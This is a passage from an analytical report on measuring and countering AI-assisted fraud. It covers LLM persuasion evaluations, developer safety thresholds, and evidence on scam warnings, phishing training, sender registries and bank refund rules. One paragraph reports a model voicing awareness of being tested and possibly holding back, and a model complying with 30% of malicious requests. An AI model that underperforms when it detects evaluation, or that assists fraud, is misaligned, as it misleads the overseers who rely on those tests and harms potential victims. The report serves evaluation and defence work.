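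### Why cost per victim is often the better measure

Success rates also leave out the offender's cost per victim, which automation changes most. This is the cost of a conversation divided by the share of conversations that end in payment. The seven-day experiment required about 1.75 hours of conversation with each partner. At the wage of $5.47 an hour used earlier, a human operator's time would cost $9.57 per participant, or $53 per installation at an 18% success rate.

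Suppose the LLM's messages for the week cost $1. Each installation would then cost $2.17 at the LLM's measured rate of 46%, or $5.56 at the human's rate of 18%. Even $5.56 is about 90% less than the human's cost per installation. The case for uplift therefore doesn't depend on the uncertain gap between the two rates, and a model could persuade fewer people than a human operator and still make fraud far more profitable.

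The cost per victim should include failed conversations, human supervision and the accounts an offender uses up. Assessors should also estimate the number of victims, because a fraud that costs $1 per victim but works on ten people does less harm than one that costs $50 per victim and works on ten thousand. They should report the cost and the success rate together, then use a model like Herley's to estimate how many more people an offender would pursue.

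### Tests with simulated victims

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often have the model they are testing try to deceive another model. OpenAI's MakeMePay is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. One model played a con artist, and another played someone who had just received some money. Evaluators can measure how often the second model pays or how much it hands over, and the two measures can rank con artists differently. One that asks for $2 will probably succeed more often than one that asks for $50, but it may collect less.

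A second OpenAI game, MakeMeSay, is still in use. The attacking model has to get another model to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game "particularly simple" and concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

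A model's failure on a simple test is reassuring only if the test is an easier version of the dangerous task. Steering a conversation towards a codeword is mostly a word puzzle, whereas fraud depends on trust. A model could lose every game and still win a lonely person's trust by keeping them company for months. The newer model scored lower than the older one, which suggests that the game doesn't measure general ability either. The score also depends on the opponent, which in xAI's test was a version of the small model Grok 3 Mini. A developer that used a warier opponent would get a lower score for the same model.

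Other benchmarks measure whether a model is willing to help with fraud. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of requests. Refusals make a model harder to misuse, but the refusal rate doesn't measure its ability. A developer testing ability has to use a version that doesn't refuse, because otherwise a low score may show only that the model declined. The developer should also check whether the model recognised the test and held back. In xAI's separate alignment audit, Grok 4.20 voiced awareness of being tested in 9% of cases, and the company acknowledges that the model may have been aware in other cases without voicing it.

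A score against simulated victims can support a forecast only if it tracks human behaviour, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In the marketplace simulation described earlier, most of the conversations that ended in payment did so by the third turn, which seems too quick for a wary stranger. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini, it used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with people, so simulating the victim also changed how the persuader behaved.

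Counting manipulative techniques isn't a good substitute for observing people either. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal, yet the two versions usually had similar effects on participants. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, but this doesn't prove that they backfire, since the model may have used them more with people who were already resisting.

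To validate a simulation, researchers should test the same models on people and on simulated victims, then compare both the rankings and the rates. Six models are barely enough, because two unrelated rankings of six would have a correlation of at least 0.83 in either direction about 6% of the time. Researchers can also check simulated victims against known results. In the more realistic version of the Exeter letter experiment, a larger prize had no overall effect, so simulated victims that respond strongly to prize size are not behaving like those recipients. Researchers would have to repeat the validation for new models, because a model may learn to exploit quirks that only simulated victims have.

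Even without validation, simulations can measure the cost of a conversation and reveal whether an agent contradicts itself after hundreds of messages. They can also help researchers choose which versions of a model to test on people.

### The thresholds developers use

Some developers commit to extra safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four such risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and had to give it a single grade. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses GPT-4o's persuasion tests as its main example because OpenAI put mixed findings for different formats under one "medium" label. It argues that readers need to see what the developer tested, the comparison it used, its rule for the threshold, the safeguards in place and the remaining uncertainty.

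In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tracked risks should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the removal, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejected it outright.

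The announcement doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Fraud is clearly plausible and measurable, and its total cost is severe, but it is an old crime and losses build up gradually. Most victims recover nothing, so the harm to them is often irremediable. OpenAI's approach lets investigators see actual misuse instead of a laboratory substitute, but only after release and only on OpenAI's own services.

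Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and doing so is likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It has added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm from weapons and from misaligned models, but not from manipulation.

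Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. In a study of 610 people in Britain, some talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while others read cards. The researchers measured opinions, donations and willingness to sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results were not near the level that would trigger an alert, but the report does not give that level.

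A study of this size can't rule out an increase that would matter for fraud. In total, 421 people talked to a chatbot. Even if that many had talked to each model, the study would often miss a difference of less than about 10 percentage points at rates near 50%. If offenders used a new model in frauds that account for 5% of American losses, and it doubled the share of people who paid, losses would rise by $3.4 billion a year on Gallup's estimate. If that share rose from 1% to 2%, a test with 421 people per model would yield on average about four payments with the old model and eight with the new one, a difference that often arises by chance. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a large increase that builds up over several small steps, none of them significant on its own. The fixed comparison with cards helps to guard against this.

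The threshold also concerns a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour, but much of the extra harm from fraud could come from lower costs. A model as persuasive as its predecessor at a tenth of the price would get the same result on the test. To cover fraud, the company would need to measure the cost per victim, compare the model with a trained operator, and test a request that goes against the participant's interests.

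Developers have continued to test for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a long chapter on it that includes independent external testing. By contrast, xAI relied on the codeword game alone in April, and described the danger as disinformation rather than fraud.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to keep testing, because it lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. One developer's framework, held by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A codeword score or a count of manipulative phrases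 is therefore weak evidence under the code. But a test before release can't observe significant harm, so developers have to estimate it from smaller outcomes and should publish their assumptions.

### Ethical limits and substitutes

Researchers can't take people's savings to test whether a model could defraud them. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they use small, apparent losses as an indicator. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video and read an explanation of the study, then had to take a quiz to confirm they understood it.

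Researchers can raise the stakes safely by letting participants earn money over several weeks, so that it feels like their own, and returning whatever they lose. If each of the 4,600 people in a trial comparing rates of 1% and 2% had $50 at risk, the payments would cost $230,000. Few university laboratories could afford that, but it is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

Another option is to ask people in advance whether they would accept an unannounced test within the next six months. Knowing this would make them warier, so the measured success rates would probably be too low, but comparing the model with a human operator would still be fair if both approached people who had received the same warning. Researchers can also end the test just before any harm occurs. A test page can record that someone tried to pay or started to enter a password, then immediately explain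 the study without taking or storing anything.

Long relationships are harder to imitate in an experiment, because participants may feel betrayed even if they lose no money. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they have not tested. Chat records from actual frauds are the best substitute, because they show who paid after months of conversation and studying them deceives nobody. Researchers do have to protect the victims' identities.

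The hardest decision is whether to include especially vulnerable people. Excluding anyone who has memory problems or has been defrauded before protects them from distress, but it also removes many of the people who lose money to fraud, so the model will look safer than it is. The staged calls in Chicago show that an ethics board may approve a harmless deception of very old people, including some with dementia. A cautious design would start with less vulnerable volunteers and include others only if the early participants showed no lasting distress. A relative or carer would be ready to help explain the test afterwards.

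## Teaching and warning potential victims

Researchers can also test defences using the staged frauds and small stakes of a capability evaluation. The cheapest defence is to tell people about fraud. Education teaches them how fraud works in general, forewarning alerts them to an attempt that may soon reach them, and a warning at the moment of decision appears while they are reading a suspicious message or making a payment. Trial results range from a large immediate improvement to no effect, partly because the trials measure different things.

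### Spotting scams and refusing them

A trial can measure what people know, how well they tell real messages from fake ones, how they react to a simulated scam they weren't told about, or how much money they lose. People taking a quiz know that some of the messages are fake and have time to look, while someone who receives a real scam may be busy or frightened and isn't expecting one.

In a survey by Japan's National Police Agency, 70.7% of fraud victims already knew the offenders' method, and 67.4% never considered that it might be fraud. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, suggested that people forget warnings when they need them, and tested the idea online with 162 people. Some read an invented warning that con artists use white letters on a black background to make readers gullible. Everyone then saw a white-on-black advertisement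 for bottled water, and half did sums while reading it. Among careful readers, the warning raised ratings of how manipulative the advertiser was from 4.20 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Among people doing sums, it made almost no difference (4.35 and 4.47). Yet 76 of the 79 people who had read the warning recognised it afterwards, so most of those doing sums had remembered it without using it.

The police survey leaves out people who escaped, so it doesn't prove that knowing a fraud method is useless. If 90% of those people also knew the method, someone who knew it would have been about 73% less likely to become a victim than someone who didn't, even though most victims knew it. That would fit the Better Business Bureau sample, in which people who already knew about a scam were much less vulnerable to it.

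### Better judgement or more suspicion

A lesson can help people tell fraud from genuine offers, or it can merely make them suspicious of everything. Only a trial that includes genuine messages can separate the two. Researchers record the share of scams that people label as scams (hits) and the share of genuine messages that they label as scams (false alarms). They then calculate

sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

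criterion: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a leaning towards answering "scam".

*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) used this method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with 106 younger and 108 older adults. Participants judged 24 emails, half of them scams, then did a short activity and judged another 24. One group read a list of warning signs, including wrong addresses, misspellings, urgency and requests for sensitive information. A second group also practised finding the signs in three emails, and a control group got no advice.

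| | Scams labelled as scams | Genuine emails labelled as scams | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice group, before | 70% | 41% | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Practice group, after | 81% | 54% | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Control group, after | 67% | 37% | 0.77 | −0.05 |

The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, so they differ slightly from the study's own figures. Practice made people more likely to call an email a scam, whether it was a scam or genuine. Neither sensitivity nor bias differed reliably between the age groups. The practice group also became more confident, although its overall accuracy did not improve.

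Suppose 5 in every 100 emails a person receives are scams. At these rates, after the training they would catch about half a scam more per 100 emails and reject 12 more genuine ones, or about 22 more genuine emails rejected for each extra scam caught. This could still be worthwhile if a missed scam costs thousands of dollars and a rejected genuine email takes only a phone call to sort out. But people who keep rejecting genuine messages may stop following the advice. The second test came immediately after the activity, so the study didn't measure how long the caution lasts.

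### Lessons that need reminders

A larger trial did find that lessons made people better at telling fraudulent investments from genuine ones. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, tested short online lessons on a representative sample of 1,976 American adults. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same information and a third received nothing. The lesson covered five techniques: promises of exorbitant returns, claims of expertise, claims that many similar people have invested, urgency, and gifts that create a sense of obligation. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a genuine one, on a scale from 1 to 10. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got a reminder in the other format.

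| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Video only | Text only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, immediately | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | – |
| Genuine offer, immediately | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, after six months | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

After six months, a single lesson had no detectable effect, but the reminder lowered willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by about 0.55 points, roughly a quarter of the immediate effect. It did not significantly reduce interest in genuine offers. The results were similar for offers that participants had not seen before, so they had learned something they could apply to new cases.

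The investments were hypothetical, and there was no persuasive stranger on the phone. Even people who had received the reminder preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones (5.2 against 4.6). Burke and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of the reminder went to the two-thirds of participants with higher cognitive ability. In the lowest third, people who had only read the text put the chance of a loss from the fraudulent offers 5.9 percentage points lower than people who had received no lesson did. That may be due to chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups, but it is a reason to test leaflets on the people they are meant to protect.

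Research on prebunking also finds that effects fade. Prebunking, or inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. Most of this research concerns false news. A 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 people found that games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. Wide distribution is feasible, since researchers have shown such videos to 5.4 million YouTube users. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that text and video worked for about a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. It is reasonable to extend prebunking to fraud, but refusing someone who asks for help is harder than rejecting a headline.

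### Forewarning people who have paid before

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) used a more realistic test. Volunteers from AARP phoned people who had fallen for telemarketing frauds and warned them about one of two types of scam, while a control group answered questions about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a mock offer to help them apply for a government grant, for a fee of $279. The caller asked people only to accept a package of information and an invoice.

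According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, warnings about the same scam and about a different scam both made unequivocal acceptance less common. The same-scam warning led to more outright refusals, while the different-scam warning led to more sceptical acceptances, in which people voiced doubts but still took the package. A trial that measured only scepticism would not have shown this difference. The same-scam warning worked after two weeks but not after four, whereas the different-scam warning still worked after four.

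Someone who knows a scam's story can recognise it without judging whether the caller is honest. Someone warned about a different scam has to notice the resemblance during the call. Specific knowledge may fade faster because it depends on remembering details, while a general wariness of callers can survive without them. This explanation is plausible but untested. The difference in durability also needs to be replicated, because the experiment in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) had 895 participants, only about 150 for each combination of message and delay. Offenders can also change the story, which makes a specific warning useless however well people remember it.

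A 2003 AARP trial reached 119 people whose names were on call lists the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Those who had received a warning were less susceptible to a fraudulent sales pitch within the next five days. In both trials a volunteer spoke to each person, which costs far more than a mass message and probably holds people's attention better.

### A bank's message to its customers

Jensen and colleagues used actual fraud cases to study the effect of a mass warning. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent the warning through its online banking portal, mainly to customers over 40. The researchers compared 247 customers who had suffered fraud in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 others. They checked whether the risk changed differently for people who received the warning, and whether it differed between customers on either side of the age limit. They found no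 significant effect with either method. The proportion of victims among customers over 40 rose disproportionately after the message.

The advice was sensible. It told customers to hang up on anyone who asked for their login code and to call the bank, and 149 of the 247 cases were phone fraud. But some customers may never have noticed the message, and others may have forgotten it by the time an offender called.

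The study could also have missed a useful effect. Suppose about 100 victims over 40 and 24 younger ones would normally appear in each half of the year. With so few cases, a study would usually miss a one-third reduction among the older group. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't show that the message had no effect.

### Phishing training at work

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method. Over eight months, 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre, received one simulated email a month. Four groups each saw a different lesson when they clicked, and a control group saw an error page.

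The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails used. The trained groups' average was 1.7 percentage points lower, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If an employer happened to send easier-to-spot emails each month, clicks would fall even if nobody had learned anything, so a trial needs an untrained control group.

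More than half the lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed fewer than 24% of them. Staff who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Warnings on the emails themselves did much better in an earlier field study. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. A short banner saying that an email looked suspicious cut dangerous actions, such as entering a password, from 2,994 to 998. A longer banner that listed reasons was not significantly better. Voluntary training increased dangerous actions. Employees who were sent to a training page after a mistake performed 2,730 in total, compared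 with 2,155 in the group without the page. Of the employees who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe.

The two-thirds reduction is the upper end of what a banner could achieve, because the researchers knew which emails were fake. A real filter misses some scams and flags some genuine emails as scams, and people may learn to ignore the banners.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by Lain's team, did find small gains from training. But Ho and colleagues point out that emails warning staff of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. A large reproduction by Rozema and Davis (2025), *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached the conclusion in its title. All these studies concern a single email, so they are better evidence about initial contact than about frauds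 where an offender builds trust over weeks.

### Why a trusting victim dismisses a warning

How much a warning changes someone's mind depends on what that person already believes. Suppose a payment app shows a warning on 80% of fraudulent transfers and 5% of genuine ones. Someone who sees the warning should multiply their estimate of the odds of fraud by 80/5, or 16.

| Belief that the payment is a fraud | Before the warning | After it | After it, if the app also warns on half of genuine transfers |
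|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful customer | 30% | 87% | 41% |
| Trusting victim | 1% | 14% | 1.6% |

A victim who already trusts the scammer can fully understand a warning and still conclude that the payment is probably safe. In advance-fee fraud, even a warning that raises much more doubt may not prevent a payment, because a small fee can seem worth risking for a large prize. Warnings should therefore reach people before they trust the scammer, and should rarely appear on genuine payments.

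Offenders also impersonate the institutions that issue warnings. An anti-fraud expert at Spar Nord told Jensen and colleagues that there was "something weird" about a bank telling people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who thought the offender seemed official were more likely to lose money in each of the three types of scam for which the researchers could measure losses. *Mental States*, an interview study of mobile scams, found that the scams reinforce the emotions that lead people to comply.

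Some people ignore warnings because they think the warnings are for others. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a finding that 95.2% of victims of the "It's Me" scam had believed they would not be deceived. A 2004 book chapter co-written by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, as summarised by the Stanford Center on Longevity, argues that people must recognise their own vulnerability before they take in such advice. Once a victim trusts the offender, a conversation with another person or a delay in the payment may be needed instead of a written warning.

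### Which advice survives AI

A warning sign is useful if it is common in fraud and rare in genuine messages. Suppose 40% of scam emails contain obvious spelling mistakes, compared with 2% of genuine ones. Finding a mistake then multiplies the odds that an email is a scam by 20. If offenders use LLMs and the share of scams with mistakes falls to 2%, a mistake no longer helps distinguish scams from genuine emails. Advice to look for mistakes could even do harm, because people who follow it may find flawless writing reassuring.

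The same reasoning applies to odd voices and stock phrases, because listeners usually mistake a cloned voice for the real one and an LLM can word every message differently. The misspellings taught in the UCLA study are therefore a poor basis for future lessons.

Warning signs in the request itself should remain more useful, because the offender loses something by removing them. Even if an AI system writes the messages well, the fraud still benefits from secrecy and urgency, which keep victims from checking the story, and from unusual payment methods, which may be harder to trace or reverse. An offender who dropped the deadline would probably lose some victims, judging by the experiments on time limits cited in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*.

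This prediction is an inference, and the trials support only part of it. Burke and colleagues taught people to notice features of the offer, such as urgency and exorbitant returns, and the lesson carried over to new offers. But people rather than AI wrote those offers, and the study didn't compare this advice with advice about style. Spar Nord's message also concerned the request but had no measurable effect, so even correct advice may not change what people do.

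Some frauds also lack these signs. Romance baiting can continue for months without a deadline, and buying coins on a fake dating app may look like any other small purchase. If AI lowers the cost of conversation enough for scammers to profit from small payments, such cases will become more common. A rule against sending or investing money at the suggestion of someone known only online would cover more of these frauds, though it would also rule out some legitimate transactions.

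Researchers could test this prediction directly by randomly assigning people to receive advice about style, advice about requests or no advice. Several weeks later, they would send everyone genuine messages and harmless imitations of fraud, some written by people and some by AI. If the prediction is right, advice about style should help mainly against the human-written imitations, while advice about requests should help against both kinds.

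### Choosing a measure and judging small effects

The best approach depends on what an organisation knows and controls. A company that runs an email service or payment app can warn people at the moment of decision, the approach with the best field evidence, at least for phishing. A consumer agency that has a list of past victims, or learns that a particular scam is spreading, can forewarn people and repeat the message within about two weeks. General education suits organisations that know neither who is at risk nor which scam is coming, if they budget for reminders.

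Despite the disappointing trials, defenders of education can argue that even a small effect is worthwhile if the teaching costs little. Gallup estimates losses at $254 per American adult a year, or about $64 over three months. A message that costs 10 cents per person would pay for itself if it reduced three months of losses by 0.16%. Counting three minutes of each reader's time at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour adds $1.73, which raises the required reduction to a still modest level of about 2.9%.

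This argument is stronger for consumer fraud than for phishing at work, because each consumer who refuses to pay avoids a separate loss, while an intruder may need only one employee to click. At the hospital's average click rates, a phishing email sent to 50 employees would get at least one click more than 99% of the time, whether or not they had been trained.

Even cheap measures need testing because they can do harm, as the company's training page may have done. But detecting small effects requires enormous trials. Detecting a 1% relative reduction in Gallup's yearly rate of 5.8% would take about 2.5 million people per group. Few researchers can recruit so many, but a large bank could send its next warning to a randomly chosen half of its customers first and compare the two halves' losses before sending it to the rest.

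## Stopping the contact or the payment

A warning leaves the decision with someone who may already trust the offender. Phone companies, online platforms and banks can instead block a message, remove an account or stop a payment, whatever the victim believes. The best evidence that such controls reduce losses comes from Britain, where losses to bank-transfer scams fell by about a fifth after a new rule made banks refund victims. That figure excludes scams that victims took more than six months to report. Elsewhere the evidence is mostly falls in national totals, which can have other causes.

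### Sender registration and call blocking

The sender of a text message can often choose the name that appears on the recipient's phone, so a fraudster can pose as a bank. A sender registry reserves each name for the organisation that registered it. Singapore opened one in March 2022 and made registration compulsory in January 2023 for every organisation that sends texts under a name. Phone companies there label texts from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM".

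According to IMDA, Singapore's telecommunications regulator, scam cases involving text messages fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. Phone companies had also begun to block calls from abroad that displayed a Singaporean number. About 700 million such calls came in during the first nine months of 2022, and 18 million in the same months of 2023. The controls probably caused most of these declines, because they were large, sudden and specific to the channels involved.

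Total scam cases still rose by 68% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). *Organisations in SMS registry to roll out ‘likely scam’ alerts* reports that text messages accounted for only about 8% of scam reports in mid-2022, so a 70% cut would have removed less than 6% of all cases. Similarly, in Australia in 2025, scam contacts by text fell from 77,365 to 29,058, while losses to scams that began online rose by 21%, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*.

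Some offenders now send their texts through Apple's iMessage, which sends them over the internet and so avoids the phone companies' filters. In August 2026 Singapore extended its anti-scam code for messaging services to Apple and Google.

Honest users face fees and missed calls because of these controls. The Singaporean registry charged firms S$500 to join and S$200 a year for each sender name, and a small business that doesn't register has its messages labelled as likely scams. More than 1.3 million subscribers have chosen to block all calls from abroad, which also stops genuine ones.

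A registry checks who sent a message, not how it is worded, so using an LLM to write better texts doesn't help an offender get past it. But offenders have many other ways to reach people.

### Removing accounts and adverts

Most of those other ways are online. Online platforms were the first point of contact in 89% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2026. In Britain, 66% of cases in which victims authorised the payment began online and another 17% began by phone or text, according to Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026), which reproduces a release by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Banks have an interest in stressing the role of online platforms, since banks pay the refunds and want platforms to do more.

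Since September 2025, Singapore has issued four directives ordering Meta, Apple and Google to act against scams, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026). Meta, for example, has to remove adverts and accounts that impersonate government office-holders. In the first half of 2026, scam cases that began on Facebook fell by 36% from a year earlier.

Scam cases fell by 14.1% on regulated platforms and by 14.4% overall. Regulated platforms therefore did no better than the rest, although the police say the fall there demonstrates the importance of such safeguards. Facebook's much steeper fall is more convincing evidence. Over the same period, cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 17%, perhaps partly because offenders moved there.

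Counts of removed accounts and websites are even weaker evidence. Singapore's police disrupted more than 52,200 scam websites in the first half of 2026, up 72% on a year earlier, and referrals by Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam web addresses in 2025. These figures measure effort, and how much the removals reduced losses depends on how many people would have paid through each site and how quickly offenders replaced it. AI tools make replacements cheaper.

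Removal also harms people whose accounts are taken down by mistake. In September 2026 Singapore's parliament debated a bill that lets police order companies to disable suspected scam accounts. Opposition member He Ting Ru asked the government to publish error rates, the number of appeals and the time taken to correct mistakes (*Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*, 2026). Without these figures, nobody can weigh the benefit of faster removal against the harm of mistaken removals.

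### Checking the payee's name

When a customer sets up a transfer, the bank can compare the name they typed with the name on the receiving account. This check is most useful against pretext fraud, because someone who believes they are paying a builder or the tax office has a reason to stop if the account belongs to a stranger.

Britain's largest banks began introducing this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of transfers. Consumers still lost £460 million in 2023 to scams in which they authorised the payment, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Losses might have been higher without the check.

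The check can't help when the victim expects to pay the person named on the account, such as a supposed lover or investment firm agent. Offenders can also explain away a mismatch in advance. In Singapore, the PayNow transfer service let customers choose a nickname that was shown to payers. Scammers used these nicknames to pose as other people and organisations, so banks withdrew the feature in June 2026.

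Honest payees sometimes fail the check too, because a shop may trade under one name and bank under another. If this happens often, customers learn to ignore mismatches.

### Delays, holds and restriction orders

A delay gives the victim time to talk to someone and the bank time to investigate the receiving account. Singapore's main banks impose a waiting period when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025 they have also blocked or held payments that would drain most of a large balance.

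FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, lets firms hold a suspicious withdrawal or trade for 15 business days if the customer is 65 or over, and for up to 55 if the firm investigates and reports its concerns. Many states have similar laws, some of which cover banks. Most of these rules allow holds but don't require them, so their effect depends on how willing firms are to risk upsetting customers. Some also require firms to report suspected exploitation. This can increase reported cases even if fraud falls, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult.

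Payment holds delay far more genuine money than stolen money. In the year after October 2024, British consumers lost £116 to authorised-payment scams for every £1 million they sent through Faster Payments, the main instant transfer system. If a bank's software held half of the fraudulent money and only 0.5% of the genuine money, it would hold £58 of fraud and about £5,000 of genuine payments for every £1 million sent, or about £86 of genuine money for each £1 of fraud. Banks therefore concentrate on riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and customers who make those payments honestly bear most of the inconvenience.

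Some frauds take too long to discover for a payment delay to stop them. In Singapore, cases involving Pokémon trading cards more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to 605, mostly because sellers took payment for "pre-orders" with delivery months away. A buyer who had to wait a day before paying would learn nothing new, because the cards would not be due for months.

A few victims insist on paying even after the police have told them about the fraud. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict these victims' accounts. An order lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the police had issued 18 orders, about one for every 1,900 scam cases reported in that year.

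The outcomes suggest that an order delays a victim's payments more reliably than it changes the victim's mind. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that the police had issued 12 orders by mid-February 2026. They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk, two had run for the full six months, and nine were still in force. The orders place a heavy burden on victims, and ten of the 12 had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The ministry decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as transaction limits, because banks said these would require major changes to their systems.

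### Limits on cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse, so the best time to intervene is before the victim buys any. Many victims buy it through an exchange. Others use cryptocurrency machines, which look like cash machines but accept banknotes and send cryptocurrency to any address the customer enters. Since 2024, California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day at any one operator's machines.

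A daily limit splits a large loss into smaller payments. A victim told to deposit $15,000 would need 15 days with one operator, during which a relative might notice or the victim might have doubts. But a victim who trusts the offender can use machines run by several operators or open an account with an exchange, and the limit does not stop a fraud that takes $500. It has little effect on honest customers unless they rely on the machines for large cash purchases.

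Cryptocurrency losses in Singapore fell by 43% in the first half of 2026, to S$65.5 million. The police suggest that a new tracing team and public education may have helped. Their figure covers only cryptocurrency sent from victims' own accounts or wallets. They also describe more victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, so some offenders may have switched to these forms of payment, which software cannot put on hold.

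### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who authorise a domestic transfer because of a scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, but neither exception applies if the victim's vulnerability contributed to the loss. The rule gives banks a reason to prevent fraud, and they can choose how to do it.

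The effect was greatest on banks that receive stolen money. Few had previously paid anything when a fraudster used one of their accounts. Many now monitor incoming payments more closely to find mules, who pass on stolen funds. One firm told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls, which included holding risky payments.

Frontier Economics, which the payments regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, compared scams in the first year of the rule with those between April and December 2023. After adjusting for seasonal patterns, it found that monthly losses were about 21% lower, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

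No group of banks was exempt from the rule, so the evaluation can't establish how much of the fall the rule caused. Its evidence comes partly from differences among firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, as we would expect if the prospect of paying refunds had changed their behaviour. Some of this difference would have appeared without the rule, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve and those with weak controls had more room to do so. But the worst firms had started with at least 25 times the fraud rate of the best, too large a gap to be mostly bad luck, and firms' own accounts also support the view that refunds changed their behaviour. The rule probably did reduce fraud, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

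Figures from UK Finance appear to contradict this, with losses to authorised-payment fraud rising by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. However, UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. If someone paid into a fake investment scheme in May 2024 and the claim closed in 2025, the loss is included in UK Finance's 2025 figure even though the payment came before the rule. Investment fraud, which accounts for much of the rise, takes up to 18 months on average to come to light.

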